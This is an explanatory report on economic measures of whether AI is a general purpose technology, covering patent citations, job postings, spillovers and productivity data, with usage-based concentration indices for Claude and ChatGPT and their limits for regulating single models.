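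Burning Glass Technologies provided the data, about 202 million online job postings in the United States collected between January 2010 and October 2019. Goldfarb and colleagues chose the technologies from the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies from the consultancy Gartner. They kept every technology listed between 1995 and 2019 that also appeared as a skill in the job data. This left 21, including machine learning, blockchain, nanotechnology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. They excluded tablets, mobile phones and drones because these were too broad to match with particular skills.

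### How the job posting test works

The researchers looked for the same three features as in the patent studies, using four measures.

They judged how widely industries used a technology from the spread of its job postings. To judge whether it was still improving, they measured the number of its research postings and their share of all its postings. Research postings were those that asked for skills in research methods or in laboratory, medical or clinical research. They also measured how widely the research postings were spread across industries, as a sign that companies were using the technology to develop their own products.

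They measured spread with the Gini coefficient, which economists usually use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if a technology is equally common in every industry and approaches 1 if the technology appears in only one.

The Gini coefficient and the patent generality index can lead to very different conclusions about how widely a technology is used. Suppose an economy has 100 industries of equal size, and a technology is equally common in ten of them and absent from the rest. The generality index is 0.9, which suggests wide use because no single industry dominates. The Gini coefficient is also 0.9, but this indicates that the technology is concentrated, because 90 industries do not use it at all. Those 90 industries matter when measuring breadth of use, so the Gini coefficient seems the better choice.

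### The case for machine learning

Some of the 21 technologies were hard to separate. In 2019, 54 per cent of postings for natural language processing (AI that deals with text and speech) and 36 per cent of postings for data science also asked for machine learning. The researchers grouped these three with big data, data mining and business intelligence, and used machine learning to represent the group in a ranking of 16 technologies. The table shows six of the 16 in 2019.

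| Technology | Gini, all postings | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 | 19,772 | 13.0% | 0.60 |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 | 11,274 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Robotics | 0.57 | 6,405 | 6.1% | 0.64 |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 | 6,354 | 1.6% | 0.74 |
| Nanotechnology | 0.90 | 441 | 40.8% | 0.94 |
| CRISPR | 0.95 | 2,609 | 71.1% | 0.90 |

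Machine learning ranked first in the number of research postings and in their spread across industries, fourth in the share of postings that involved research, and fifth in overall spread. No other technology did so well on all four measures. Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that the machine learning cluster was "relatively likely" to be a general purpose technology. They could not rule out cloud computing, robotics or telecommunications, partly because economists have no agreed way to weigh the measures.

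Nanotechnology did badly on everything except research share, although it had scored above information technology on the patent generality index. Both results can hold because nanotechnology patents may be useful to inventors in many fields while few industries hire specialists in it. Choosing between patents and postings therefore partly means deciding whether to measure how widely a technology affects other fields or how widely it is used.

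The rest of the cluster also did well, except for natural language processing. Business intelligence, data mining and data science were all more widely spread across industries than machine learning, and data science had the most research postings of all. Natural language processing, which ChatGPT would make the most famous branch of AI three years later, had the fewest research postings and the narrowest spread in the cluster.

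### Can postings predict anything?

Goldfarb and colleagues checked their measures against a version of Petralia's. For each technology, they searched patents for the same keywords, then counted the matching patents and the classes they belonged to. Technologies that were widely spread in job postings tended to have more patents in more classes.

By contrast, technologies with a higher share of research postings tended to have fewer patents. A high share may mean that hardly anyone outside a laboratory uses the technology yet, as with CRISPR.

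The researchers also tested whether postings could predict patents five years later, after accounting for earlier patents. All four measures helped predict the number of patents, but only the spread of research postings helped predict the number of patent classes, and that result disappeared when the gap was six years. This is useful evidence that postings can predict growth, but much weaker evidence that they can predict breadth.

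Job postings do not remove the need for hindsight either. Machine learning had only 7,255 postings in 2010, compared with 152,002 in 2019, and they were concentrated in fewer industries. Goldfarb and colleagues say that the same test in 2010 would not have identified machine learning as widely used. In 2012, an image recognition contest called ImageNet revealed the commercial potential of deep learning, the technique behind much of the later growth. They warn that quantum computing, which ranked near the bottom in 2019, could also become widely used later.

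The test can also miss technologies that are too old. Electricity and the internet are so familiar that employers rarely list them as skills for research jobs.

Goldfarb and colleagues also only rank technologies. They had no score above which a technology counts as general purpose, because their data did not cover the rise of one that economists already accept as general purpose. The closest case was telecommunications, which other studies have classed as general purpose, but it was already mature by 2010. A technology's rank also depends on what else is on the list. To use the test as a trigger, a regulator would need a fixed threshold and would have to allow for employers who advertise for fashionable skills without hiring anyone.

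### The OECD's study of generative AI

Hötte's patent data and Goldfarb's job-posting data both end in 2019, so they reveal little about generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published in June 2025, Calvino, Haerle and Liu looked for the earlier studies' three features in generative AI.

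To judge how widely the technology is used, they sorted generative AI patents from 2000 to 2023 by area of application and found more than 21 areas. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* gives four of the counts:

| Area | Generative AI patents |
|---|---|
| Software | 32,780 |
| Life and medical sciences | 5,994 |
| Business solutions | 5,473 |
| Banking and finance | 1,420 |

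The number of areas the patents cover suggests breadth, but software has about 23 times as many patents as banking and finance.

Because patents do not record use, the OECD researchers also looked at adoption. Across OECD countries, 8 per cent of firms used AI in 2023. An analysis of chatbot conversations from the winter of 2024–25 found that people in 36 per cent of occupations used generative AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. These figures are compatible because a technology can be used in many occupations even if most firms in each sector do not use it. Both figures are also old for a technology that changes this quickly.

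The evidence that AI was improving came from computer science. Training compute for AI models had grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and newer models scored better on tests of reading, science and mathematics. The test scores are more direct evidence of improvement, because growth in compute only shows that developers are putting more resources into their models.

To see whether generative AI leads to further inventions, the researchers again used citations. More than 80 per cent of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years. Those published in 2018 had citations from 34 fields, including medical technology and transport. The researchers also found chains in which a generative AI patent influenced an invention in another field, which then influenced later work on generative AI. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory predicts this feedback between a technology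 and its users.

A three-year window makes the test quicker, but it leaves out most of the period when inventors in distant fields might adopt an idea. Every patent in the citation test also predates ChatGPT, so the result mostly concerns the methods that led up to today's chatbots.

Calvino and colleagues write that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as a general purpose technology, but they describe the evidence as early. They expect that productivity gains may take time and will depend partly on government policy.

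### Disagreement among other studies

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?* differed, concluding from AI patents that AI may be bringing about a change on the scale of earlier technological revolutions. It found that AI innovators were shifting from the core computing industries to other services, and that AI was helping to produce further inventions.

Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli (2022), in *Automation and related technologies*, disagreed. They mapped US patent applications in AI and robotics from 2002 to 2019 and concluded that the new knowledge did not amount to a technological revolution. Part of the disagreement may arise because researchers asked different questions. A technology can be broad without being revolutionary if it spreads to many industries while building steadily on what engineers already knew.

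AI's largest effect may be on research itself. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish general purpose technologies from "inventions in the method of invention", which make it easier to discover other things. An earlier version of their paper uses the microscope as its example of such an invention. Relatively few people need a microscope at work, so a count of industries or job postings could make the microscope look narrow despite its large effect on medicine.

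## How are spillovers across sectors measured, and what do they show for AI?

Patents and job postings show who is inventing with a technology and who is hiring for it, but not whether it makes anyone more productive. To find that out, economists look for spillovers, which are benefits to firms or sectors other than the one that made or paid for an innovation. For example, if a hospital schedules its ambulances using an idea from a software company's route-planning program, without paying for the research behind it, the hospital's gain is a spillover, but the company's profit from selling the program is not.

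### Growth accounting

Output can grow because firms use more labour, machines and materials, or because they get more out of the same amount. Growth of the second kind is called total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Statisticians calculate it as whatever remains after they subtract the growth in inputs:

TFP growth = growth in output − sum of (each input's growth × its share of costs)

To work out how much a technology adds to growth, economists separate making it from using it. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, use an equation for growth in output per hour that simplifies to:

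Contribution = (m × a) + (u × k)

Here m is the size of the industry that makes the technology, relative to the whole economy, and a is that industry's TFP growth. The variable u is the share of national income that goes to owners of the new equipment, and k is the growth in that equipment per hour worked. The first term is the production effect and the second is the use effect.

Between 1760 and 1800, for example, the British steam engine industry had a weight of about 0.2 per cent and TFP growth of 3 per cent a year. Income from steam engines was 0.1 per cent of national income, and the number of engines per hour worked grew by about 4 per cent a year. Steam therefore contributed (0.002 × 3) + (0.001 × 4), or 0.01 percentage points a year, to national growth. The contribution was small because so little of the economy made or used steam engines.

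This method needs figures for output, prices, working hours, equipment and purchased inputs in every industry. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish them for 63 industries. According to BEA (2026), makers of computers and electronics contributed over a quarter of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2024, though they accounted for only about 1.5 per cent of the economy's value added.

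A spillover would appear in the TFP growth of the industries that use the technology, mixed with everything else that makes them more efficient. Neither term in the equation is a spillover, because the production effect stays in the industry that makes the technology and the use effect comes from equipment that firms paid for.

Highfill and Samuels (2026) recount in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that economists looked for such spillovers from computers but found limited evidence of them. By the early 2000s, they report, most economists agreed that making and investing in information technology accounted for over a quarter of recent US growth. The limited evidence of spillovers is a problem for using them to identify general purpose technologies, because the computer is a standard example of one.

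### Weighted spillover pools

A more direct method is to estimate how one sector's productivity responds to research or investment in other sectors. Some sectors' research is more useful to a given sector than others', so the researcher weights each sector's spending and adds up the results to form a pool:

Pᵢ = Σ (wᵢⱼ × Rⱼ), for every sector j except i

Rⱼ is research spending in sector j, and wᵢⱼ is how close sector i is to sector j. Closeness can be technological, based on whether two sectors patent in the same classes, or commercial, based on how much one buys from the other. The researcher then runs a regression:

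Productivityᵢ = a + (b × Rᵢ) + (c × Pᵢ) + other factors + error

The coefficient b captures the return on a sector's own research, and c captures the spillover.

In a hypothetical three-sector economy, software and machinery have a closeness of 0.4, machinery and farming 0.5, and software and farming 0.1. Research spending is in millions of dollars.

| Sector | Own research | Calculation | Spillover pool |
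|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 100 | (0.4 × 40) + (0.1 × 10) | 17 |
| Machinery | 40 | (0.4 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) | 45 |
| Farming | 10 | (0.1 × 100) + (0.5 × 40) | 30 |

If software companies spend another $50 million on AI research, the pool rises by $20 million for machinery and by $5 million for farming. If c is 0.02 percentage points of productivity growth per million dollars, productivity growth rises by 0.4 percentage points in machinery and 0.1 in farming.

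The result depends heavily on the weights. Farmers may patent nothing that resembles software but buy a lot of it to plan their crops. If weighting by purchases raised farming's weight from 0.1 to 0.4, farming would gain as much as machinery. A researcher can therefore make the same technology look broader or narrower by measuring closeness between sectors differently.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, applied this method to research by US firms. A competitor's research can provide useful ideas but can also take away customers, so they used two pools of other firms' research, one weighted by technological closeness and the other by how much the firms' markets overlapped. The benefits outweighed the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that did the research. To identify causal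 effects, they used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter a firm's research spending for reasons largely unrelated to other firms' productivity.

Gains can also feed back to the bank where they began, as in *The Innovation Tax* (2026), which studies AI adoption by US banks and allows one bank's productivity to affect its neighbours', which then affects the first bank's. In such a model, c alone does not give the full spillover.

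### Citation flows between sectors

Researchers can also add up patent citations by sector. The flow from sector i to sector j is:

Fᵢⱼ = Cᵢⱼ ÷ Cⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the number of citations that sector j's patents make to sector i's patents, and Cⱼ is the total number of citations that sector j's patents make. If farming patents make 200 citations and 30 of them are to software patents, the flow from software to farming is 30/200, or 0.15. The flow from farming to software may be quite different.

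*The Impact of Boundary Spanning Scholarly Publications and Patents* maps citations between 468 patent classes. Patents on prostheses, a class that includes heart pacemakers, cite clockmaking patents more often than clockmaking patents cite them. Classes for basic components and methods, such as adhesives, tend to receive more citations than they make, as expected of a general purpose technology. But so does the class for fax machines, because television and computing patents came later and cited it. A surplus of citations may therefore reflect a technology's age.

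It is also unclear how much weight a distant citation deserves. *Should an R&D manager refer to distant technical fields* describes a study in which Nemet and Johnson sorted citations by how far apart the citing and cited patents were in the classification system. They found that computing and communications patents that drew more on other classes were later cited less.

This method requires patent records and a way to match patent classes to sectors. Like other patent measures, the flows provide no information about productivity.

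### Why spillovers are hard to identify

The coefficient c measures a spillover only if no third factor raises both a sector's productivity and its neighbours' research. An economic boom can raise both, since companies sell more and have more to spend on research. Researchers can subtract each year's average change across all sectors, but this doesn't remove a shock that mostly affects a few closely linked sectors.

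Companies also choose whether to adopt a technology. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) summarizes research on French firms by Calvino and Fontanelli, who found that AI users were more productive mainly because already productive firms were more likely to adopt AI. Firms that developed AI in-house were an exception.

The way prices are measured can also make the software industry's own progress look like a spillover. If a program becomes twice as good but costs the same, statisticians may record no change in the software industry's output. The improvement then appears as productivity growth at the companies that buy the program.

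A new technology may also require slow and expensive changes before it brings benefits. Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, gives the example of a company that pays employees to reorganize its work around AI. The reorganization is an investment, but standard accounts record only its cost, so measured productivity falls. Later, the company benefits from an asset that the accounts never recorded, and measured productivity rises too much. Economists call this the productivity J-curve. Syverson's work with Brynjolfsson and Rock on other technologies found that measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade.

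The early losses can also be real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI initially became less productive, built up stocks of unfinished goods, bought robots and cut workers. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average. A study may therefore find no gain because its data were collected too soon after adoption.

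### The delay with computers

Computers took about fifty years to produce a surge in productivity. Baily and colleagues point out that by the end of the 1940s, engineers had invented the transistor and worked out the fundamentals of system design, and computing had begun to get steadily cheaper. The surge came in the 1990s, so an official who waited for it before calling the computer a general purpose technology would have waited decades.

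Some of the delay came from the statistics. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity figures, and Highfill and Samuels note that economists took about 13 more years to agree on how much computers had contributed. In the meantime, statisticians had to improve their measures of computer prices, and BEA did not count software as investment until 1999.

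Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to affect productivity sooner because the industry behind it is already large. Producing and delivering software accounts for about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engine production reached only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology arrived. This is a good reason to expect a larger early contribution, but companies still have to reorganize their work.

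### What industry data show for AI

US output per hour grew about 1.5 per cent a year in the 2010s and about 2.2 per cent a year from mid-2022, according to Syverson. AI alone is unlikely to have started this acceleration, because AI investment was still small in 2022. Comparing industries that use AI to different degrees is more informative.

*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compares AI adoption with growth in output per hour across industries between late 2023 and mid-2025. Productivity typically grew about two points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher. But adoption accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in growth, and 3 per cent of the variation in how much each industry added to the national acceleration. Manufacturing, for example, added more than the information sector despite using less AI.

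The gains were also concentrated. From late 2022 to mid-2025, industries that made up about 64 per cent of the economy made no net contribution to productivity growth. Çakır Melek and Miller suggest that AI may still be spreading, as computers once did.

Syverson made a similar comparison and again found a positive relationship, but could not rule out chance. Much of the uncertainty came from retail, where productivity accelerated sharply even though few firms used AI. Without retail, the relationship was more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against excluding a sector just because it doesn't fit the pattern.

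Highfill and Samuels compared industries before and after 2022, when public interest in AI took off. They classed an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. In these industries, average TFP growth rose from 0.75 per cent a year before 2022 to 2.01 per cent in 2022 and 2023. In the others, it fell from 0.47 to −0.41 per cent. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

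(2.01 − 0.75) − (−0.41 − 0.47) = 2.1 percentage points a year

About two fifths of this effect comes from the fall in the other industries, which may be unrelated to AI. When Highfill and Samuels instead classified industries by their AI use in 2018, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. The AI-intensive group also includes the information sector, which both makes and uses AI, so the result does not isolate effects on other sectors.

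With another year of data, BEA found that TFP grew faster in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries than in the whole economy between 2021 and 2024. The nine included film and sound recording, and real estate, though the real estate figures may reflect data problems. BEA does not claim that AI caused the growth.

Bontadini and colleagues used software as a stand-in for AI and found a much larger contribution. Making and using software accounted for about half of the 2 per cent annual growth in US output per hour between 2017 and 2024. Use alone added 0.67 percentage points, about two thirds of it outside the software industries. The effect is broad, but it includes plenty of software unrelated to AI, and most of it comes from investment that the users paid for.

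### Evidence from individual firms

Firm data let researchers compare companies within the same industry. But Babina (2026) warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that different datasets can lead to different conclusions, much as patents and job postings do.

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measured firms' AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. According to ITIF, a US think tank, firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more total factor productivity growth over the six years to 2024. The researchers checked that industry shocks, the pandemic and earlier trends did not explain the result. The change over time fits the J-curve, although the technology also improved.

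These are gains to firms that invested in AI themselves. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, come closer to measuring a spillover. They used job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace how AI workers moved between more than 16,000 US companies. For each firm, they then combined the AI investments of the companies it hired from. The spillovers were two to three times larger than those from other information technology, after adjusting for the size of the workforce. But firms gained little unless they hired from companies that had few layers of management and experimented rapidly. The study measures spillovers between firms, which may be in the same sector, so it does not show how widely the benefits spread across the economy.

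Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that reported gains from AI were largest in finance and high-skill services. The San Francisco Fed's *Firm Growth from the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (2026) reports that firms that develop AI patents grow faster than firms with other kinds of patents, but that AI's effect is not yet visible in the economy as a whole.

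### Generative AI as a research tool

Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is probably both a general purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention. Bontadini and colleagues place deep learning in both categories too, but class steam power as general purpose only. Hybrid corn was only an invention in the method of invention, because it gave breeders a new way to develop seed for each region but had few uses outside farming.

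Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI is general purpose because it is spreading, its costs are falling, and other developers build products on it, such as software that helps robots map their surroundings. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

As evidence that AI improves research, Baily and colleagues describe how scientists can use it to sharpen a telescope image, analyse large amounts of text, simulate an experiment or draft a grant application. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI on their conference calls in connection with research. This evidence shows that researchers use AI, but not how much more they discover with it. Baily and colleagues also point to a 50 per cent rise in US AI patents, but this rise had happened by 2019, before ChatGPT.

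*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) provides more direct evidence by identifying when companies installed AI products. After installing them, these companies patented more than companies that had not adopted AI. Their new patents also received more citations and had higher generality, and the effects were not concentrated in high-tech firms. Inventing AI seems less widespread. *The Value of AI Innovations in Non-IT Firms* (2024) found AI inventions in only a small subset of companies outside the information technology industry.

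If AI's main effect is on research, its spillovers will be especially hard to trace. A chemist might use AI to find a better battery material that makes delivery vans cheaper to run ten years later. The productivity gain would appear in transport, and nothing in the accounts would connect it to AI.

### Forecasts based on tasks

Because adoption takes so long, some researchers try to forecast a technology's breadth from the tasks people do at work. In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) asked online workers to rate 2,069 work activities against 23 statements about whether a machine could learn them. Most occupations included some tasks suitable for machine learning, but few if any consisted entirely of them. Concierges had one of the highest suitability scores, and massage therapists had the lowest.

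*GPTs are GPTs*, by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, is the best-known study of this kind for language models. The title refers to both OpenAI's models and general purpose technologies. The researchers used O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. As Bontadini and colleagues explain, a task has direct exposure if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A broader measure also counts tasks for which this would require additional software built on the model. For example, the software might grade a pile of essays using a teacher's marking scheme.

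In the 2023 preprint, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half exposed. These estimates are based on the models of early 2023 and what the researchers expected people to build with them.

Economists use exposure as the starting point for productivity forecasts. In one rough calculation reported by Bontadini and colleagues, 30 per cent of tasks are exposed to AI, firms can profitably automate 20 per cent of those, and automation cuts the cost of the automated tasks by 30 per cent over ten years. The annual productivity gain is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 10, or 0.18 percentage points. Exposure is one of four numbers in this calculation, and the others are just as uncertain. Forecasts of AI's effect on annual growth in output per hour range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. In *Aggregate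 Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) add up forecasts for 65 US industries and project total factor productivity gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year.

Later evidence supports part of the forecast. Baily and colleagues report that Eloundou and her co-authors found the highest exposure among scientists and technologists, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude show especially heavy use by programmers and scientists. By the end of 2025, half of US workers had used AI at work, but only 13 per cent used it daily. A representative Census Bureau survey found that about 17 per cent of US firms used AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey found 88 per cent in November 2025, but large corporations were heavily represented in its sample.

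Exposure scores also depend on the researcher's assumptions, as Baily and colleagues note, and they go out of date. In a 2018 study, animal scientists and archaeologists were among the five occupations least suited to machine learning. In a study five years later, scientists as a group were among the most exposed to language models. The two studies covered different technologies, so a forecast made for one generation of AI may be a poor guide to the next.

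Exposure is a prediction about where people could use AI, whereas a spillover is a benefit that someone has received. A task can be highly exposed even if nobody uses AI for it, perhaps because the law forbids it or customers dislike it. Plasterers had one of the lowest exposure scores in 2018, but they would still benefit if a chemist used AI to develop a plaster that dries faster.

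## Can the economists' measures be applied to a single AI model?

Economists test whole technologies, such as electricity or machine learning, whereas the AI Act puts duties on the developer of a particular model. A technology can be general even if many of the products that use it are not. Electricity powers almost every machine in a hospital, for example, but an electric doorbell has only one use. Evidence that AI is a general purpose technology therefore doesn't show whether a given model can do many tasks or only one, such as playing chess.

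Economists also expect a general purpose technology to keep improving. A single model normally can't meet that condition because its parameters usually stay fixed after release. AI improves mainly because developers replace old models with new ones.

### Why the tests do not transfer

A single AI model could in principle be widely used and lead to further inventions, but the data economists use to detect this arrive too late. As Goldfarb and colleagues point out, patent citations mean little until about a decade after an invention. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about three months after Opus 4.5. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing. At that pace, Anthropic would release six more versions before anyone could read or cite an application filed when a model came out.

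A model may also have no patent to cite. Developers can patent a training method or a chip, but they tend to protect the model through secrecy or a licence. If a developer patents a training method and uses it to train ten models, a later citation of that patent would not show which model had been useful.

Job postings provide data sooner but are no more precise about which model is involved. An employer may ask for experience with machine learning, or even with ChatGPT, but has little reason to name a specific version, since it may be obsolete by the time the new employee starts.

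Productivity data are the hardest to connect to a single model. Suppose an insurer uses one company's model to write claims letters and another's to write software, and it switches suppliers and reorganizes its claims department in the same year. Its accounts will show one change in output per hour, which nobody can divide between the models and the reorganization. National statistics are even coarser because they combine all the insurers in the country.

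Better data would not fully solve this. If the insurer's favourite model had never existed, the insurer would probably have bought a rival company's model and done almost as well. The effect of any one model, compared with a world that lacks only that model, may therefore be close to zero even if AI as a whole has a very large effect.

### A concentration index for use

The formula for the patent generality index can be applied to a single AI model because it works for any set of shares. A researcher replaces a patent's citations with the model's uses, and patent classes with sectors or occupations. The index is still one minus the sum of the squared shares.

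Here are two invented models:

| Sector | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 40% | 50% |
| Education | 15% | 25% |
| Business | 15% | 25% |
| Arts | 10% | 0 |
| Science | 10% | 0 |
| Office work | 10% | 0 |
| Index | 0.765 | 0.625 |

For model A, the squares are 0.16 for software, 0.0225 each for education and business, and 0.01 each for the other three sectors. They add up to 0.235, which gives an index of 0.765. Model B's squares add up to 0.375, so its index is 0.625. Model A has the broader use, as expected from the table.

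Now suppose the regulator uses a shorter list of sectors that combines science with software, office work with business, and arts with education. Model A's shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and its index falls to 0.625. Model B's index does not change, because its three sectors fall into different groups. The two models now have the same score, though people use them as before.

Dividing each score by the highest score possible corrects for the length of the list only if everyone uses the same list. The maximum is 0.833 for six classes and 0.667 for three. If each developer counted only the sectors where it had customers, model A would reach 92 per cent of its maximum and model B 94 per cent, so the narrower model would score higher. A regulator would have to fix the list before seeing any data, and the choice would still be arbitrary because a "use" has no natural size.

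### Scores from published data

Anthropic publishes detailed usage figures in its Economic Index, which it builds with a program called Clio. Clio groups conversations with Claude by subject, so staff can study the totals without reading what anyone wrote. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* that Clio matches each conversation to the closest of nearly 20,000 work tasks in the O*NET database. The researchers then assign the tasks to occupations, and the occupations to 22 broad groups.

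Anthropic (2025) reported the largest groups in a sample of about a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Computing and mathematics made up 37.2 per cent, arts and media 10.3, education 9.3, office work 7.9, science 6.4, and business and finance 5.9. The squares of these six shares add up to 0.171. The other groups shared the remaining 23 per cent. None of them had more than 5.9 per cent, so their squares add between 0.003 and 0.013. The index was therefore about 0.82, compared with a maximum of 0.95 for 22 groups, and computing accounts for most of the difference.

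Anthropic (2026) found that by November 2025, computing made up 34 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website and app, and education made up 15 per cent. These shares put the index between 0.79 and 0.85. Companies can also connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API). Computing made up 46 per cent of API traffic and office work 13 per cent, so the index there was at most 0.76. Claude therefore looks broad or fairly narrow depending on which customers a regulator counts.

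The choice of classes makes an even larger difference. On Claude.ai, the most common task was correcting errors in software, with 6 per cent of conversations. Since no task had a share larger than 0.06, the sum of the squared shares can't be larger than 0.06 either, so the index for individual tasks was at least 0.94.

ChatGPT gives a similar result. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of them. Even if these three topics had equal shares, the index could not be much above 0.79. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49 per cent of messages asked for information or advice, 40 per cent requested a piece of work, and 11 per cent expressed a view or feeling. The index for these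 three classes is 0.59.

| Product and date | Classes | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, winter 2024–25 | 22 occupational groups | 0.82 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | 22 occupational groups | 0.79 to 0.85 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 | Individual tasks | At least 0.94 |
| Claude API, November 2025 | 22 occupational groups | At most 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Topics | At most about 0.79 |
| ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Three kinds of intent | 0.59 |

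This table does not show that people use Claude more broadly than ChatGPT. More than a third of Claude's use fell into a single group, whereas programming was a small part of ChatGPT's. The categories also differ. Anthropic uses 22 classes, each a line of work, while ChatGPT's topics are fewer and each cuts across many occupations. For example, a lawyer and a novelist may both want help with writing.

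The formula also treats all classes as equally important, although some employ far more people than others. In the first edition of the Economic Index, transport had 9.1 per cent of US workers and 0.3 per cent of conversations, while farming had 0.3 per cent of workers and 0.1 per cent of conversations. A developer could raise its score by winning customers in either. A regulator who cares about effects on the economy might prefer to measure how far a model's use differs from the make-up of the workforce. Anthropic makes this kind of comparison for US states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical.

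### The effect of the sample

With a million conversations, random error is tiny, and Hall's correction for patents with few citations makes no difference. The selection of conversations is a larger problem. Handa and colleagues left out business customers. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes companies' accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represent business and technical use.

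The results also depend on when use is sampled. Anthropic's ten most common tasks made up 24 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 but only 19 per cent in February 2026, which suggests that use had become broader. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) gives several reasons. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to the API, and new subscribers were bringing more casual questions. Coursework had also fallen from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the week of the sample. These changes have little to do with how many things Claude can do. The computing group's share was roughly unchanged at 35 per cent, so the shift appears in the figures for tasks but hardly in those for occupations.

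Anthropic (2026) has since switched from one-week samples to continuous ones. In the new data, personal conversations rise from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline in April as on an average day in May. A regulator who relied on a single week could get a different score depending on which week they chose.

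How a product works can also change the count. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, breaks a job into many small requests to the model, and Clio may label each one as a separate task. A programmer's request for one new feature can therefore appear in the API data as several different uses of Claude.

To protect privacy, Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, so rare uses are missing. The omission has little effect on the concentration index, because very small shares have even smaller squares. It matters more for simple counts, such as Anthropic's finding that in 49 per cent of occupations, Claude has performed at least a quarter of the tasks. That count is also cumulative, so it can rise merely because Anthropic has collected more data.

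OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorts messages into 53 categories and reports that the cumulative number users had tried had doubled six months after they signed up. This measures the breadth of a typical user, which can differ from the breadth of a model. If a million people each used a model for a single purpose that nobody else shared, the model's use would be extremely broad even though each person's use was as narrow as possible.

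### Who is using which model?

An occupational label describes the task, and the user may have a different job. Handa and colleagues give the example of questions about nutrition, some of which come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers were 23 per cent of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for things other than managing. Sorting by user would therefore give management nearly six times the weight it has when Anthropic sorts by task. Economists who count a technology's customers by industry are closer to sorting by user, while the AI Act's definition is about tasks.

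The published figures also describe products, and a product may run on several models. Claude.ai lets users choose between Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found that Opus, the most capable of the three, handled 51 per cent of all conversations by paying users, but 55 per cent of those about computing and 45 per cent of those about education. If a third of paying users' conversations were about computing, it would make up about 36 per cent of Opus's use and 31 per cent of the cheaper models' use. The most capable model could therefore easily have the narrower range of uses, because people save it for difficult work.

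Only the provider has the records needed to separate one model from another. It also decides how to draw the sample, which classes to use and when to publish. Anthropic uses Claude to sort conversations into classes. It changed the version of Claude between two of its reports in 2025 and 2026, and notes that different versions can produce different results, though the effect is usually modest. Anthropic releases its summary data for others to analyse, but outsiders can't check the labels against the private conversations.

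These arrangements are reasonable for research, but would be much less so if a legal duty depended on the score, because a developer could lower its score by merging two classes or leaving out a product. Publication is also voluntary. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index page still listed June 26 as the date of its last update.

### When breadth of use misleads

Even a perfect record of use could misrepresent what a model can do. If people in all 22 occupational groups used the same spelling corrector equally often, its index would be 0.95, the highest possible, although it does one simple job. Claude's API traffic scored at most 0.76, although Claude can correct spelling, write software, explain a contract and plan a lesson.

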